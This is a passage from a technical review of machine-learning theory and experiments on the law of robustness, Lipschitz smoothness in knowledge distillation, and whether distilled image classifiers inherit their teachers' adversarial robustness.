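Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Madry and colleagues' adversarial training experiments on MNIST, but stressed that the comparison is highly speculative. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Multiplying the 60,000 training examples by the 784 pixels in each image would give a threshold of 47 million parameters. But handwritten digits don't fill all 784 dimensions, and two studies estimate their effective dimension at slightly above 10. Using effective dimensions from 15 to 150, Bubeck and Sellke estimated a threshold between 1 and 10 million parameters. This is much closer to the 3 million figure than the 60,000 expected from counting examples alone.

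The comparison is not like for like, though, because the law concerns training error and a Euclidean Lipschitz constant, whereas Madry and colleagues measured accuracy on new images under max-norm attacks. MNIST also has no obvious noise level, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest using the few per cent of images that good networks get wrong as the noise level.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" predicts that robust ImageNet networks need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The prediction assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. One of the two studies the paper cites estimates the dimension at about 40, which lowers the threshold to 560 million parameters. Most of these networks train on only about 1.2 million images, which lowers it further to 48 million. Reasonable inputs can change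 the prediction by a factor of more than 1,000, so it doesn't show that current networks are too small.

### Inputs without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues remove the assumption of isoperimetry. For any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1, they prove a lower bound of order ε√(n/p), which lacks the factor of √d. They conclude that a number of parameters comparable to the number of examples may be enough for a smooth fit. However, a weaker lower bound doesn't show that fewer parameters suffice, and the stronger bound still applies if the inputs satisfy isoperimetry.

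An argument by von Berg and colleagues exposes a more serious weakness. Any function with values between −1 and 1 already satisfies a simple concentration inequality. Without assumptions about the inputs, knowing L improves on that inequality only if L is below 2 divided by the diameter of the input space, a threshold of 1 for this ball. If p is small enough for the bound of Wu and colleagues to force L above 1, the simple inequality already implies that, with high probability, no function in the family fits the noise, whatever its L. So the theorem, though correct, can't show that a successful fit had to be steep.

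Their second theorem applies to models of any size and architecture. Fitting the noise forces L to be at least of order ε · n^(1/d), because points in a bounded space get closer together as n grows, and noise gives neighbouring points different labels. If n grows faster than exponentially in d, no model can fit the noise with a fixed L.

Image datasets are far from this limit. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.014 with all 784 dimensions, and about 2.3 if the effective dimension is 13. The theorem also divides n^(1/d) by more than 768 before multiplying by ε, so forcing L above 1 in ten dimensions would take more than 10^28 examples.

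Wu and colleagues call this the curse of big data and suggest that shrinking a very large training set may improve robustness. This doesn't follow for networks that avoid fitting the noise. It also conflicts with the CIFAR-10 results, where adding hundreds of thousands or millions of images made networks more accurate and more robust.

They also prove that, for some distributions, any learning method that returns a function with Lipschitz constant L needs a number of examples exponential in the dimension d to achieve low test error. With L = 1 and d = 10, a method given fewer than about 524,000 examples has an expected squared error at least 0.25 above the noise. Smoothness therefore doesn't guarantee generalisation when the true relationship is unfavourable, even for a method that doesn't overfit.

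### Replacing L with the distance to the boundary

Because L depends on the scale of a classifier's scores, von Berg and colleagues instead use S, the average input margin on new data. They prove a law for a finite family of N classifiers. Let p = ln N, which is roughly the number of parameters after rounding, and suppose that even the best classifier in the family has an error rate of at least ε on new data. With high probability, any classifier whose training error is lower than that best error rate by at least ε has

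S < (K/ε) · √(c · p/(nd)),

or a second limit of order 1/√d if that is larger. K is an unspecified constant. The proof also needs isoperimetry and at least as many parameters as examples.

This is a version of the law of robustness in which a small margin takes the place of a large L. For MNIST, where d = 784, √(p/(nd)) is 0.036 if p = n and 1 if p = nd. The proof represents each classifier by its signed distance to the decision boundary, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and applies the earlier reasoning to that function. The proof also covers networks whose internal values change discontinuously, for which L is infinite.

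The restriction to finite families matters because rounding continuous parameters can change the labels a network assigns. For example, if the label is the sign of the score w · tanh(x), changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 barely changes the score but reverses almost every label. For networks with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues therefore replace S with the average of the absolute score divided by L. For two classes, this is the average certified radius. It is never larger than S and follows a similar law.

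The guarantee is weak for easy tasks. Since ε can't exceed the best classifier's error, a best error of 1% multiplies the limit by at least 100. The bound is also still uniform, and von Berg and colleagues leave open whether Nagarajan and Kolter's objection applies to it.

Their experiments test whether margins grow with network size. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to at least 99% training accuracy with five random seeds. They estimated each test image's input margin from the smallest successful attack, up to a length of 2. For the second measure, they divided the average output margin by an upper bound on L.

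On CIFAR-10, both measures rose with width in the fully connected networks and then levelled off. Test accuracy followed a similar curve, but the weight norms didn't. Input margins also rose with width in the convolutional networks and in MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The MNIST result suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on having a finite L.

The one clear exception was the eight-layer networks on MNIST, where both measures first fell as width increased. The narrowest networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99%, while the widest needed only two, and cross-entropy keeps enlarging the margins after the labels are correct. When von Berg and colleagues trained every network for seven epochs, the measures rose with width throughout. Training time is a convincing explanation for the exception, but this also means that it can change the margins enough to hide the effect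 of size.

These results support a link between margins and generalisation, but not a very strong one. Test accuracy for the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks stayed around 50%, so even the most stable of them had a generalisation gap of almost 50 points. The comparison covers at most a handful of widths per architecture, and anything else that improves with width would show the same correlation with generalisation. The attacks may also have missed closer adversarial examples, in which case the true margins are smaller than the measured ones.

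They don't test the predicted threshold either, because the widest eight-layer network has about 36 million parameters, while nd for CIFAR-10 is 154 million. Even that many parameters may not be enough for a smooth fit. Von Berg and colleagues cite a proof by Bombari and colleagues that overparameterisation allows a smooth fit in one theoretical model of very wide networks but not in another, where the features are random and fixed.

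### From clean errors to errors under attack

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to accuracy on new data under attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address this for squared error. If an attacker can move each input by a distance ρ, a network with constant L changes its output by at most Lρ. A clean training error of R therefore becomes at most (√R + Lρ)² under attack. The error on new data is still at least σ², so the gap under attack is at least

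σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

Suppose σ² is 0.25 and the clean training error is 0.04. With L = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the training error under attack is at most 0.09, so the gap is at least 0.16. With L = 6, the guaranteed gap drops to zero. Among networks that fit the noise equally well, the smoother one therefore has the larger guaranteed gap, because its training error stays low under attack. This may partly explain why adversarially trained networks, which are smooth near their training images, can have such large gaps under attack.

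More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on L. For the whole family of Lipschitz functions, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as without an attacker. For functions with a small loss under attack, the bound also depends on ρ and on the size of that loss.

The dependence on ρ doesn't make the requirement stricter for large datasets. As n grows with ρ fixed, the new bound levels off at (σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ, while n^(1/d) keeps growing. The new bound is also positive only if ε exceeds a constant multiple of n^(−1/d). For MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.986, and ε can't exceed 1, so the bound is unlikely to be informative for images unless their effective dimension is very small. More and colleagues report no experiments, and their bounds don't involve the number of parameters.

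## Does a smoother teacher train a more accurate student?

Making a teacher smoother has often made its students slightly more accurate, even when the teacher became less accurate. In the most direct test on images, a Lipschitz penalty on the teacher raised student accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. A student can imitate a smooth teacher more closely on new inputs, but closer imitation helps only if the teacher is right. Too much smoothing also removes information that the student needs.

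### Why smooth teachers are easier to imitate

Let t(x) be the teacher's output for an input x, and s(x) the student's. Suppose the student matches the teacher within ε on every training input, and a new input x′ lies within a distance δ of some training input x. Moving from x′ to x changes the student's output by at most L_student · δ. At x the two outputs differ by at most ε, and moving back to x′ changes the teacher's output by at most L_teacher · δ. Adding these up gives

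‖s(x′) − t(x′)‖ ≤ ε + (L_student + L_teacher) · δ.

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.2 and L_student = 1, the mismatch is at most 0.45 if L_teacher is 1 and at most 2.25 if L_teacher is 10. If the outputs are probabilities, the 0.45 limit guarantees that the student predicts the same label as the teacher whenever the teacher's highest probability exceeds its second highest by more than 0.64. The 2.25 limit adds no information, because two lists of probabilities are never more than 1.41 apart.

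As with covering arguments for generalisation, the bound is useful only if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, because otherwise δ is too large. For inputs spread over a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, δ is almost always at least 1, so the bound is at least 2.05 even when both constants are 1.

The bound also assumes the worst case, in which the two outputs move in opposite directions. If the teacher and the student both compute 10x, they agree everywhere even though both Lipschitz constants are 10. So a steep teacher is not in itself a problem for a student that can be just as steep.

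A teacher whose score changes sharply between nearby inputs is a problem for a student whose score can't change as fast. Suppose two training inputs lie 0.2 apart and the teacher's score differs by 2 between them. A student with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can change its score by at most 0.2 over that distance, so its error must be at least 0.9 at one of the two inputs. This argument doesn't depend on new inputs being close to old ones, so it is a better reason to want a smooth teacher when the student is very simple.

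Neither argument covers the teacher's own accuracy. A teacher that gives the same output for every input is easy to copy but useless. The student's distance from the true probabilities is at most its distance from the teacher plus the teacher's distance from the true probabilities. Smoothing the teacher lowers this bound only if it brings the student closer to the teacher by more than it moves the teacher away from the true probabilities.

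### Why a fully trained teacher can be worse

Dong and colleagues saved a copy of a CIFAR-100 teacher every 10 epochs and trained a student on each copy. After a certain point, training the teacher longer made the students less accurate.

They explain this with the true label probabilities. Suppose 80% of people would call a blurred photograph a cat and 20% would call it a dog, but the training set labels it only "cat". According to Menon and colleagues (2021), a good teacher approximates the true probabilities, and a student that learns from these has a better generalisation bound than one that learns from single labels. But a large teacher can fit every training label exactly. If it gives "cat" a probability of practically 100%, the student learns little more than it would from the label alone.

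Distillation usually softens the outputs by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. For the cat photograph with logits of 7, 4 and 1, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2% at T = 1, but 59%, 28% and 13% at T = 4. This makes small differences between the logits easier for the student to learn, but it can't add differences that the teacher never learned.

### Learning probabilities from single labels

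A smooth teacher can learn the true probabilities by pooling the labels of similar images. For example, 100 similar photographs might each have an 80% chance of the label "cat", and 80 of them carry it. A teacher that must give them all the same prediction minimises its average cross-entropy, at 0.50, by predicting 80%. Predicting 99% would raise the loss to 0.93. A teacher without this restriction can memorise each label and bring the loss close to zero.

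Dong, Liu and Shang (2022), in *SoTeacher*, the first version of the same paper, turned this into a theorem. Cover the N training images with N_r balls of radius r, and let L be the local Lipschitz constant of the teacher's probabilities and L* that of the true ones. With K classes, the teacher that minimises the training loss under this constraint has, with probability at least 1 − q, an error of at most

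√((2κ · N_r · K / N) · ln(2/q)) + L · r · (1 + √(K(K − 1))) + 2L* · r

on at least a share 1 − 1/κ of the training images. The square root covers chance variation in the labels within each ball. The other terms cover how much the teacher's probabilities and the true probabilities vary there.

This guarantee is too weak for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images and 100 classes. The largest possible error is 1.41. For half of the images and a 5% chance of failure, the square root is below 1.41 only if there are at most 67 balls, and the term with L is below it only if L · r is below about 0.014. The teacher then gives practically the same prediction throughout each ball, so it makes at most about 67 distinct predictions, too few to recognise 100 classes.

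The later version replaces the balls with named features, such as "eye", "tail" and "wheel". Each image consists of several patches, each patch shows one feature, and each feature has its own label probabilities. The best teacher gives each feature the average label of the images that contain it. Smoothness matters only between patches that show the same feature. Two eyes that look slightly different must get similar features, but the teacher can change arbitrarily sharply between an eye and a wheel. The error bound is also larger when rotating, reflecting or resizing a patch changes its features more.

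This is a more realistic role for smoothness, but the proof contains a slip. Part of it divides by the total number of training images instead of the number that contain the feature. The printed bound therefore improves with more kinds of feature, even though each kind then has fewer examples. With 50,000 images, 10 features per image and 1,000 kinds of feature, each kind appears in about 500 images, which gives a sampling error of up to about 0.045. With 2,000 kinds, each appears in about 250 images and the error can reach about 0.063. Averaging over only the images that contain the feature would still leave a bias, because images that contain an eye, for example, contain other features too.

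The slip is in the sampling terms, not the smoothness terms. But an upper bound can show only that smoothness is sufficient, so Dong and colleagues overstate their result when they call it necessary. They also assume the network processes each patch separately, and prove only that a suitable teacher exists, not that training finds it.

More recent theory doesn't fill this gap. In *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, Li and He (2026) prove that the student's generalisation gap is at most the teacher's gap plus σ√(2D). Here D is the KL divergence between the whole process that produces the student and the one that produces the teacher, and σ measures how much the teacher's gap varies. With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a teacher whose losses change by at most 1/50,000 when one training example changes, σ is about 0.007. A divergence of 100 then adds about 0.09 to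 the teacher's gap, but a divergence of 50,000 adds 2.1, which makes the bound useless. Li and He acknowledge that the divergence may grow in proportion to the number of examples.

L does not appear in this bound. Li and He also derive a tighter version for "flat" teachers, but "flat" here means that the teacher's loss changes little when its weights change, rather than when its inputs change.

### Training image teachers with a Lipschitz penalty

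To test their theory, Dong and colleagues added two penalties to the teacher's loss. The Lipschitz penalty is the sum of the layers' Lipschitz constants, measured by adding up absolute changes because this takes little compute. The consistency penalty is the squared distance between the teacher's current prediction for an image and the average of its earlier ones. Random cropping and flipping change the image from epoch to epoch, so this penalty encourages predictions that stay stable when the image is cropped or flipped. The consistency penalty's weight rises steadily from zero during training. Together, the penalties make training about 5% slower.

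The table shows student accuracy, with the teacher's accuracy in brackets. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet figures are averages of three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 training images.

| Data and student | Standard teacher | Lipschitz penalty only | Consistency penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, narrower student | 73.73% (76.38%) | 74.34% (74.30%) | 73.81% (76.71%) | 74.35% (74.95%) |
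| CIFAR-100, shallower student | 74.87% (76.38%) | 75.20% (74.30%) | 75.21% (76.71%) | 75.39% (74.95%) |
| CIFAR-100, different architecture | 74.86% (79.22%) | 76.52% (77.73%) | 76.23% (80.01%) | 77.24% (78.49%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.19% (64.94%) | 66.39% (64.36%) | 66.48% (64.26%) | 66.83% (64.88%) |
| ImageNet | 71.30% (77.87%) | – | – | 71.45% (77.11%) |

The Lipschitz penalty alone made every teacher less accurate and every student more accurate. The gains are clearly larger than the variation between runs for the narrower student and the student with a different architecture, but not for the shallower student (0.33 points) or on Tiny-ImageNet (0.20 points). On ImageNet, both penalties together raised student accuracy by only 0.15 points in a single run. Dong and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may be large enough for an ordinary teacher to learn the true probabilities.

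They also varied the strength of the Lipschitz penalty on Tiny-ImageNet. As the penalty increased, the teacher's accuracy kept falling while the student's rose and then levelled off. This pattern is better evidence that the penalty has an effect than a single comparison would be.

The students also imitated the penalised teachers more closely. On CIFAR-100 test images, the student with a different architecture gave the same label as its teacher 80.4% of the time when the teacher was trained with both penalties, compared with 76.6% for the standard teacher. Agreement in the other pairs rose by about 2 to 2.5 percentage points. This fits the imitation argument, but smoothness may not explain all of the change because both penalties were used.

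Dong and colleagues had tuned the distillation temperature, which makes it less likely that the penalties help merely by softening the teacher's outputs. They also measured calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For the smaller CIFAR-100 teacher, the penalties reduced the average discrepancy on held-out images from 0.113 to 0.057. After each teacher's temperature was adjusted to give the best calibration, the penalties still reduced it from 0.028 to 0.016, so rescaling the outputs doesn't explain all of the improvement. However, the theory concerns probabilities on the training images, whose true values nobody knows.

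Other ways of regularising the teacher didn't have the same effect. CutMix, which trains on images assembled from pieces of two photographs, raised teacher accuracy to 78.4%, but the narrower student reached only 73.6%. An ℓ1 penalty, which pulls individual weights towards zero, lowered teacher accuracy to 73.5%, and the student again reached 73.6%. So making the teacher less accurate or its weights smaller isn't enough to improve the student.

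Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 other distillation methods and three teacher–student pairs. Average student accuracy was higher with their teachers in all 39 cases, by 0.01 to 2.25 points. But these cases reuse the same few teachers, so they aren't independent tests. For most of these methods, Dong and colleagues also halved the weight of the feature-matching loss when using their own teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher.

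The main gap in the evidence is the lack of reported Jacobian norms or Lipschitz constants for the finished teachers. The sum of the layers' constants is a poor guide to how steep a network is near the data. The experiments show that the penalty can help students, but not how much smoother it made the teachers.

### Distilling a network into a formula

Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, measured smoothness directly and used a much simpler student, a formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A search algorithm starts with 1,000 random formulas, then varies them and selects the better ones over 10 generations until one reproduces the teacher's predictions reasonably well. The teacher is a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that predicts a number, such as a house price.

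The experiments compared ordinary teachers with two kinds of smoothed teacher, one trained with a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm at the training points and the other with a penalty on the sum of the layers' spectral norms. They covered 20 datasets, with 50 trials on each. The measure of accuracy was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

Both penalties improved the average formula on every dataset. The mean gain in R² was 0.053 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 with the spectral penalty. The gains were very uneven. With the Jacobian penalty, R² rose from 0.11 to 0.33 on data about football players, but only from 0.9090 to 0.9105 on data from a power plant. Three datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain, and the median gain was about 0.03.

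The Jacobian penalty's advantage makes sense, because the spectral penalty also limits the slope in regions where the formula never has to match the teacher. But the Jacobian penalty takes more computation, especially with many inputs.

The stronger smoothing settings reduced the teachers' accuracy considerably. On the California Housing dataset, a Jacobian penalty of weight 0.3 lowered the teacher's average Jacobian norm from 34.9 to 0.39 and its R² from 0.77 to 0.56. A formula fitted directly to the data had a norm of 0.63 and an R² of 0.43, so the smoothed teacher was smoother and more accurate. Dhar and colleagues call such a teacher a "sweet spot".

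One of their measurements must be wrong, though. They report an average Jacobian norm of 34.9 for the ordinary California Housing teacher, but they give 12.5 as the product of its spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the Jacobian norm. Both figures drop sharply under either penalty, so the teachers probably did become much smoother.

A more serious problem is that, for each seed, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that performed best on the training data, but trained only one ordinary teacher. The search for a formula is partly random, so the best of eight attempts tends to beat a single attempt even if the penalty does nothing. A fair comparison would also keep the best of eight formulas from ordinary teachers. The results for the 20 datasets don't include formulas fitted directly to the data, so they can't show how often distillation is worth the effort.

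### Matching the teacher's steepness

A student can also be trained to match its teacher's smoothness. In *Lipschitz Continuity Guided Knowledge Distillation*, Shang, Duan and colleagues (2021) left the teacher unchanged and penalised the squared difference between the teacher's and student's estimated spectral norms in each block, giving later blocks more weight.

One study tested five penalty weights on each of four students, using a CIFAR-100 teacher with an error rate of 21.1%. At the best weight, the students' error rates were 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points lower than with ordinary distillation. The paper's own comparison implies a reduction of 3.9 points for one student, but it starts from that student's error without any distillation. For every student, the highest weight gave a larger error than the best one. On ImageNet, a 50-layer student trained with the penalty had an error rate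 of 21.1%, compared with 22.9% for ordinary distillation and 21.7% for its 152-layer teacher.

These gains are larger than those from smoothing the teacher, but they aren't evidence that smoothness helps. The penalty moves the student's norm in each block toward the teacher's, so it makes a student that starts out smoother than its teacher less smooth.

The estimate of the spectral norm is also doubtful. Shang and colleagues compute it from the features of a batch of images before and after each block, and assume that different images have nearly perpendicular features. But features are never negative after a ReLU, so two images have perpendicular features only if no neuron is active for both. The features of a batch of 128 images span at most 128 dimensions, so the estimate can miss the direction that the block stretches most. The method may work because it makes the two networks treat typical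 images similarly, whether or not it matches their Lipschitz constants.

### What smoothing can erase

Research on label smoothing shows how a teacher's outputs can become too uniform. Label smoothing replaces each training label with a mixture of the label and equal probabilities for all K classes. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, write it as

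new label = (1 − a) · old label + a/K.

With a = 0.1 and ten classes, the correct class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01.

Label smoothing draws all images of a class towards the same output, though unlike Lipschitz smoothness it doesn't limit how much the output changes between inputs. Suppose one cat looks a little like a dog and another a little like a fox. An ordinary teacher can give them logits of 7, 4, 1 and 7, 1, 4 for "cat", "dog" and "fox", with the same loss for both. Label smoothing penalises the difference between the "dog" and "fox" logits, so the teacher learns to treat the two cats alike. A strong Lipschitz penalty could have a similar effect if the two images are close together.

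In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that training a teacher with label smoothing can harm its student. In one experiment, a teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a slightly lower test error (0.59%), but its student had a much higher error (0.91%) than the dropout teacher's student. They concluded that label smoothing had "erased" the relative information between the logits.

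Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disagreed. In their experiments, students of teachers trained with label smoothing were about as accurate as other students on validation data, or more accurate. They argue that removing differences within a class can make similar classes easier to tell apart. They also found that, for a given student architecture, the teacher's accuracy mattered most. That doesn't hold as a general rule, because Dong and colleagues' CutMix teacher was 3.5 points more accurate than their smoothed teacher but trained a worse student.

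Distillation temperature may explain part of the disagreement about label smoothing. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) reports that, with a label-smoothed teacher, higher temperatures shift the student's features towards those of similar classes, such as a cat's towards a dog's, and make distillation ineffective. The teacher's smoothness and the temperature therefore need to be tuned together.

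In the extreme case, the teacher gives every class the same probability for every image. Tang and colleagues point out that distillation from such a teacher at T = 1 is the same as training the student with label smoothing, which can improve accuracy by making the student less overconfident. A student can therefore benefit from a teacher whose outputs contain no information about the images. We can conclude that a smooth teacher passes on useful information only if its student is more accurate than one trained with label smoothing and no teacher. Müller and colleagues made this comparison for label-smoothed teachers and found that the distilled students were no more accurate, and sometimes less. Dong and colleagues didn't make this comparison for their Lipschitz-penalised teachers.

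## Does a student inherit its teacher's robustness?

A student can inherit much of its teacher's robustness, but imitating the teacher on ordinary images doesn't guarantee any of it. The most reliable methods also train the student on perturbed images. Even then, a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) compared four teachers on CIFAR-10, and the most robust one produced the second least robust student. This is probably because some teachers are confident about images that the student can't learn to classify robustly.

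### Why clean images aren't enough

Suppose a teacher gives each number x the score t(x) = x and labels it by the sign of the score. A student with the score s(x) = x + sin(20πx) agrees with the teacher exactly at every multiple of 0.05, so it matches the teacher on all the training data if every training input is such a multiple. But an attacker who starts at x = 0.5 has to move the input by 0.5 to change the teacher's label, and can change the student's by moving it less than 0.025. The teacher's Lipschitz constant is 1 and the student's is about 64.

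This is why the bound on imitation error for new inputs includes the student's own Lipschitz constant. We could rule out this student by limiting its Lipschitz constant, by comparing the two scores at perturbed inputs, or by comparing their slopes, which are 1 and about 64 at x = 0.5. In a deep network, we can also match intermediate features. This constrains the student more than matching outputs does, although features that agree on clean images can still differ on slightly perturbed ones.

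Matching the teacher on perturbed inputs gives the clearest guarantee. If the student's probabilities stay close to the teacher's throughout the attack region, the student gives the same label wherever the teacher's top class has a large enough lead. Nobody can check every point in the region, so training searches for points with a large mismatch.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot and colleagues made an early attempt to gain robustness from distillation using only clean images. They trained a network at a high softmax temperature T, relabelled the training images with its output probabilities, and trained a second network of the same design on these labels at the same temperature. They then ran the second network at T = 1. Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of the attack they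 tested from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another.

The robustness was only apparent. At T = 20, a gap of 60 between the "cat" and "dog" logits gives the same probabilities as a gap of 3 at T = 1, so training at a high temperature produces very large logits. When T returns to 1, the gap of 60 gives "dog" a probability of about 10^−26. The gradient of the loss is then practically zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack without a usable direction. But rescaling the logits doesn't move the decision boundary, so the adversarial examples still exist.

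According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Papernot and colleagues showed that the Jacobian is inversely proportional to the temperature T. This is true for fixed logits, but training at a high temperature enlarges the logits and cancels the effect. Carlini and Wagner made one failed attack work again by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradients. Their paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used a stronger attack on MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example.

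A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack would have found a nearby adversarial example if one existed. A fair test therefore needs attacks adapted to the defence, including some that don't depend on the gradient of the usual loss.

### Training the student under attack

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, first checked what clean images alone can pass on. They then introduced adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which minimises

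α · T² · KL(student at x + δ, teacher at x) + (1 − α) · loss(student at x, y).

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the factor T² offsets the smaller gradients at high temperatures. At each step, an attack finds the perturbation δ within the attack radius that most raises the student's loss. The student therefore has to reproduce the teacher's output on the clean image throughout the region around that image, which directly encourages local smoothness. In most experiments α was 1, so the true labels affected only which δ was used.

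The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for MobileNetV2, a small network with 2.3 million parameters. The attack took 20 gradient steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Teacher (clean accuracy, accuracy under attack) | Student's training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial training | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 (94.8%, 0.0%) | Clean images only | 93.5% | 0.0% |
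| Ordinary ResNet-18 (94.8%, 0.0%) | ARD | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 (76.5%, 44.5%) | Clean images only | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 (76.5%, 44.5%) | ARD | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| TRADES WideResNet (84.9%, 56.6%) | Clean images only | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| TRADES WideResNet (84.9%, 56.6%) | ARD | 82.6% | 50.4% |

Distillation on clean images transferred most of the adversarially trained ResNet-18's robustness, so real students don't necessarily behave like the sine function. But how much transferred depended heavily on the teacher. An adversarially trained WideResNet with 45.8% accuracy under attack produced a student with only 5.5%. That student had 92.5% clean accuracy and its teacher 84.4%, so it can't have been imitating the teacher very closely on new images.

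The student's robustness seems to have come from the teacher's detailed probabilities. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels 5% of the weight in the loss, the ResNet-18's student fell from 38.2% to 9.7% accuracy under attack, while its clean accuracy rose to 91.6%.

With ARD, most of the robustness comes from attacking the student during training. Even a teacher with no robustness produced a student with 44.6% accuracy under attack. Replacing that teacher with a robust ResNet-18 added 5.6 points, which put the student 3.3 points above one trained adversarially without a teacher. The much more robust WideResNet was hardly any better as a teacher.

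On CIFAR-100, the teacher made a larger difference. An adversarially trained WideResNet had 59.9% clean accuracy and 28.4% accuracy under attack. Its MobileNetV2 student, trained with ARD, had 55.5% and 27.6%, while a MobileNetV2 trained with adversarial training alone had 55.6% and 22.8%.

### Matching gradients or features

ARD took about 41 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5 for distillation on clean images, because it searches for a new perturbation of every image at each step. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this search by penalising the distance between the gradients of the student's and teacher's losses with respect to the input image.

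They prove that a perfect student is at least as robust as its teacher if both networks are linear throughout the region that the guarantee covers. However, a perfect student has to reduce every part of the training loss to zero, including cross-entropy, which no classifier with finite logits can do. Their second result doesn't need this assumption. Within an attack radius r, the difference between the two networks' losses is at most

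γ_student + γ_teacher + loss_student(x) + loss_teacher(x) + r · ‖g_student − g_teacher‖.

Each g is the gradient of that network's loss, and each γ is the largest error of a straight-line approximation to the loss inside the region. If the two γ's are 0.1 and 0.05, the clean losses are 0.2 and 0.1, the gradients differ by 2, and r is 0.1, then the losses under attack differ by at most 0.65. Matching gradients shrinks only the last term, so a student whose loss curves sharply between the training images can still fail to inherit its teacher's robustness.

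On CIFAR-10, gradient matching with a TRADES WideResNet teacher raised a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under attack from 5.97% to 17.81% and slightly improved its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 1.5% to 37.5% for students of a robust teacher, in a setting where ARD had failed to converge. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) has the same aim but does not compute the gradients directly.

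*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) matches intermediate features instead. An image network's layers produce many channels, each a grid of values that responds to a certain pattern. For each block of layers, the method takes the largest value in every channel, scales the vector of these maxima to length 1, and penalises the squared distance between the student's vector and the teacher's. Maxima of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so overall scale doesn't affect the penalty. The method also matches the output probabilities and uses mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and their labels.

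Their first theorem bounds the student's error under attack on new data. Apart from terms for sample size and complexity, the bound is

2 · (student's training loss under attack) + (8/γ) · (distance from the teacher under attack),

where γ is a temperature. The distance compares the student's outputs with the best outputs obtainable by putting a new head on the teacher's features. Since the bound already contains the student's loss under attack, a robust teacher alone isn't enough to make it small.

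A second theorem shows that mixup losses can be upper bounds on the losses under attack, so training does not require attacks. But the theorem covers only two-class, fully connected networks under further assumptions, and it compares output labels rather than channel maxima. The evidence that the feature-matching method works is therefore mainly experimental.

Awais and colleagues used robust WideResNet teachers by Gowal and colleagues to train a 34-layer WideResNet student to 90.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% under AutoAttack. Matching only the output probabilities gave 89.4% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack. When they matched features from a single stage of the network, the middle layers passed on more robustness than the early or late ones. The method failed for very small students. A 10-layer network with 0.04% of its teacher's parameters reached only 3.8% under a 20-step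 attack, compared with 38.9% when the same network was adversarially trained.

All these methods need training images. Data-free robustness distillation is for cases where the teacher is available but its data aren't. *ProARD* (2025) cites one such method, DERD, from 2024. Data-free distillation generally has to replace the missing images with synthetic ones, so a student could match a robust teacher around the synthetic images and still differ from it around real photographs.

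### Can the target be too smooth?

ARD compares the student's output on a perturbed image with the teacher's output on the clean one. Huang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (2023) that this makes the student too smooth. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 80% for a photograph and 60% for a perturbed version that looks more like a dog. ARD's target for the student is 80% on both images, even if 60% is the better estimate for the perturbed one.

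Their method, AdaAD, evaluates both networks at the same perturbed image. It searches for the perturbation with the largest mismatch and then reduces that mismatch:

minimise, over students, the largest KL(student at x + δ, teacher at x + δ).

One teacher was a WideResNet with 86.0% clean accuracy and 57.7% under AutoAttack. Its ResNet-18 student reached 85.6% and 51.4% with AdaAD, compared with 84.0% and 48.1% with ARD. Training with a search radius of 32/255 instead of 8/255 raised the student's accuracy under the usual 8/255 attack to 54.2% and barely changed its clean accuracy. With fixed targets, the larger radius reduced clean accuracy to below 60% and accuracy under attack to below 40%.

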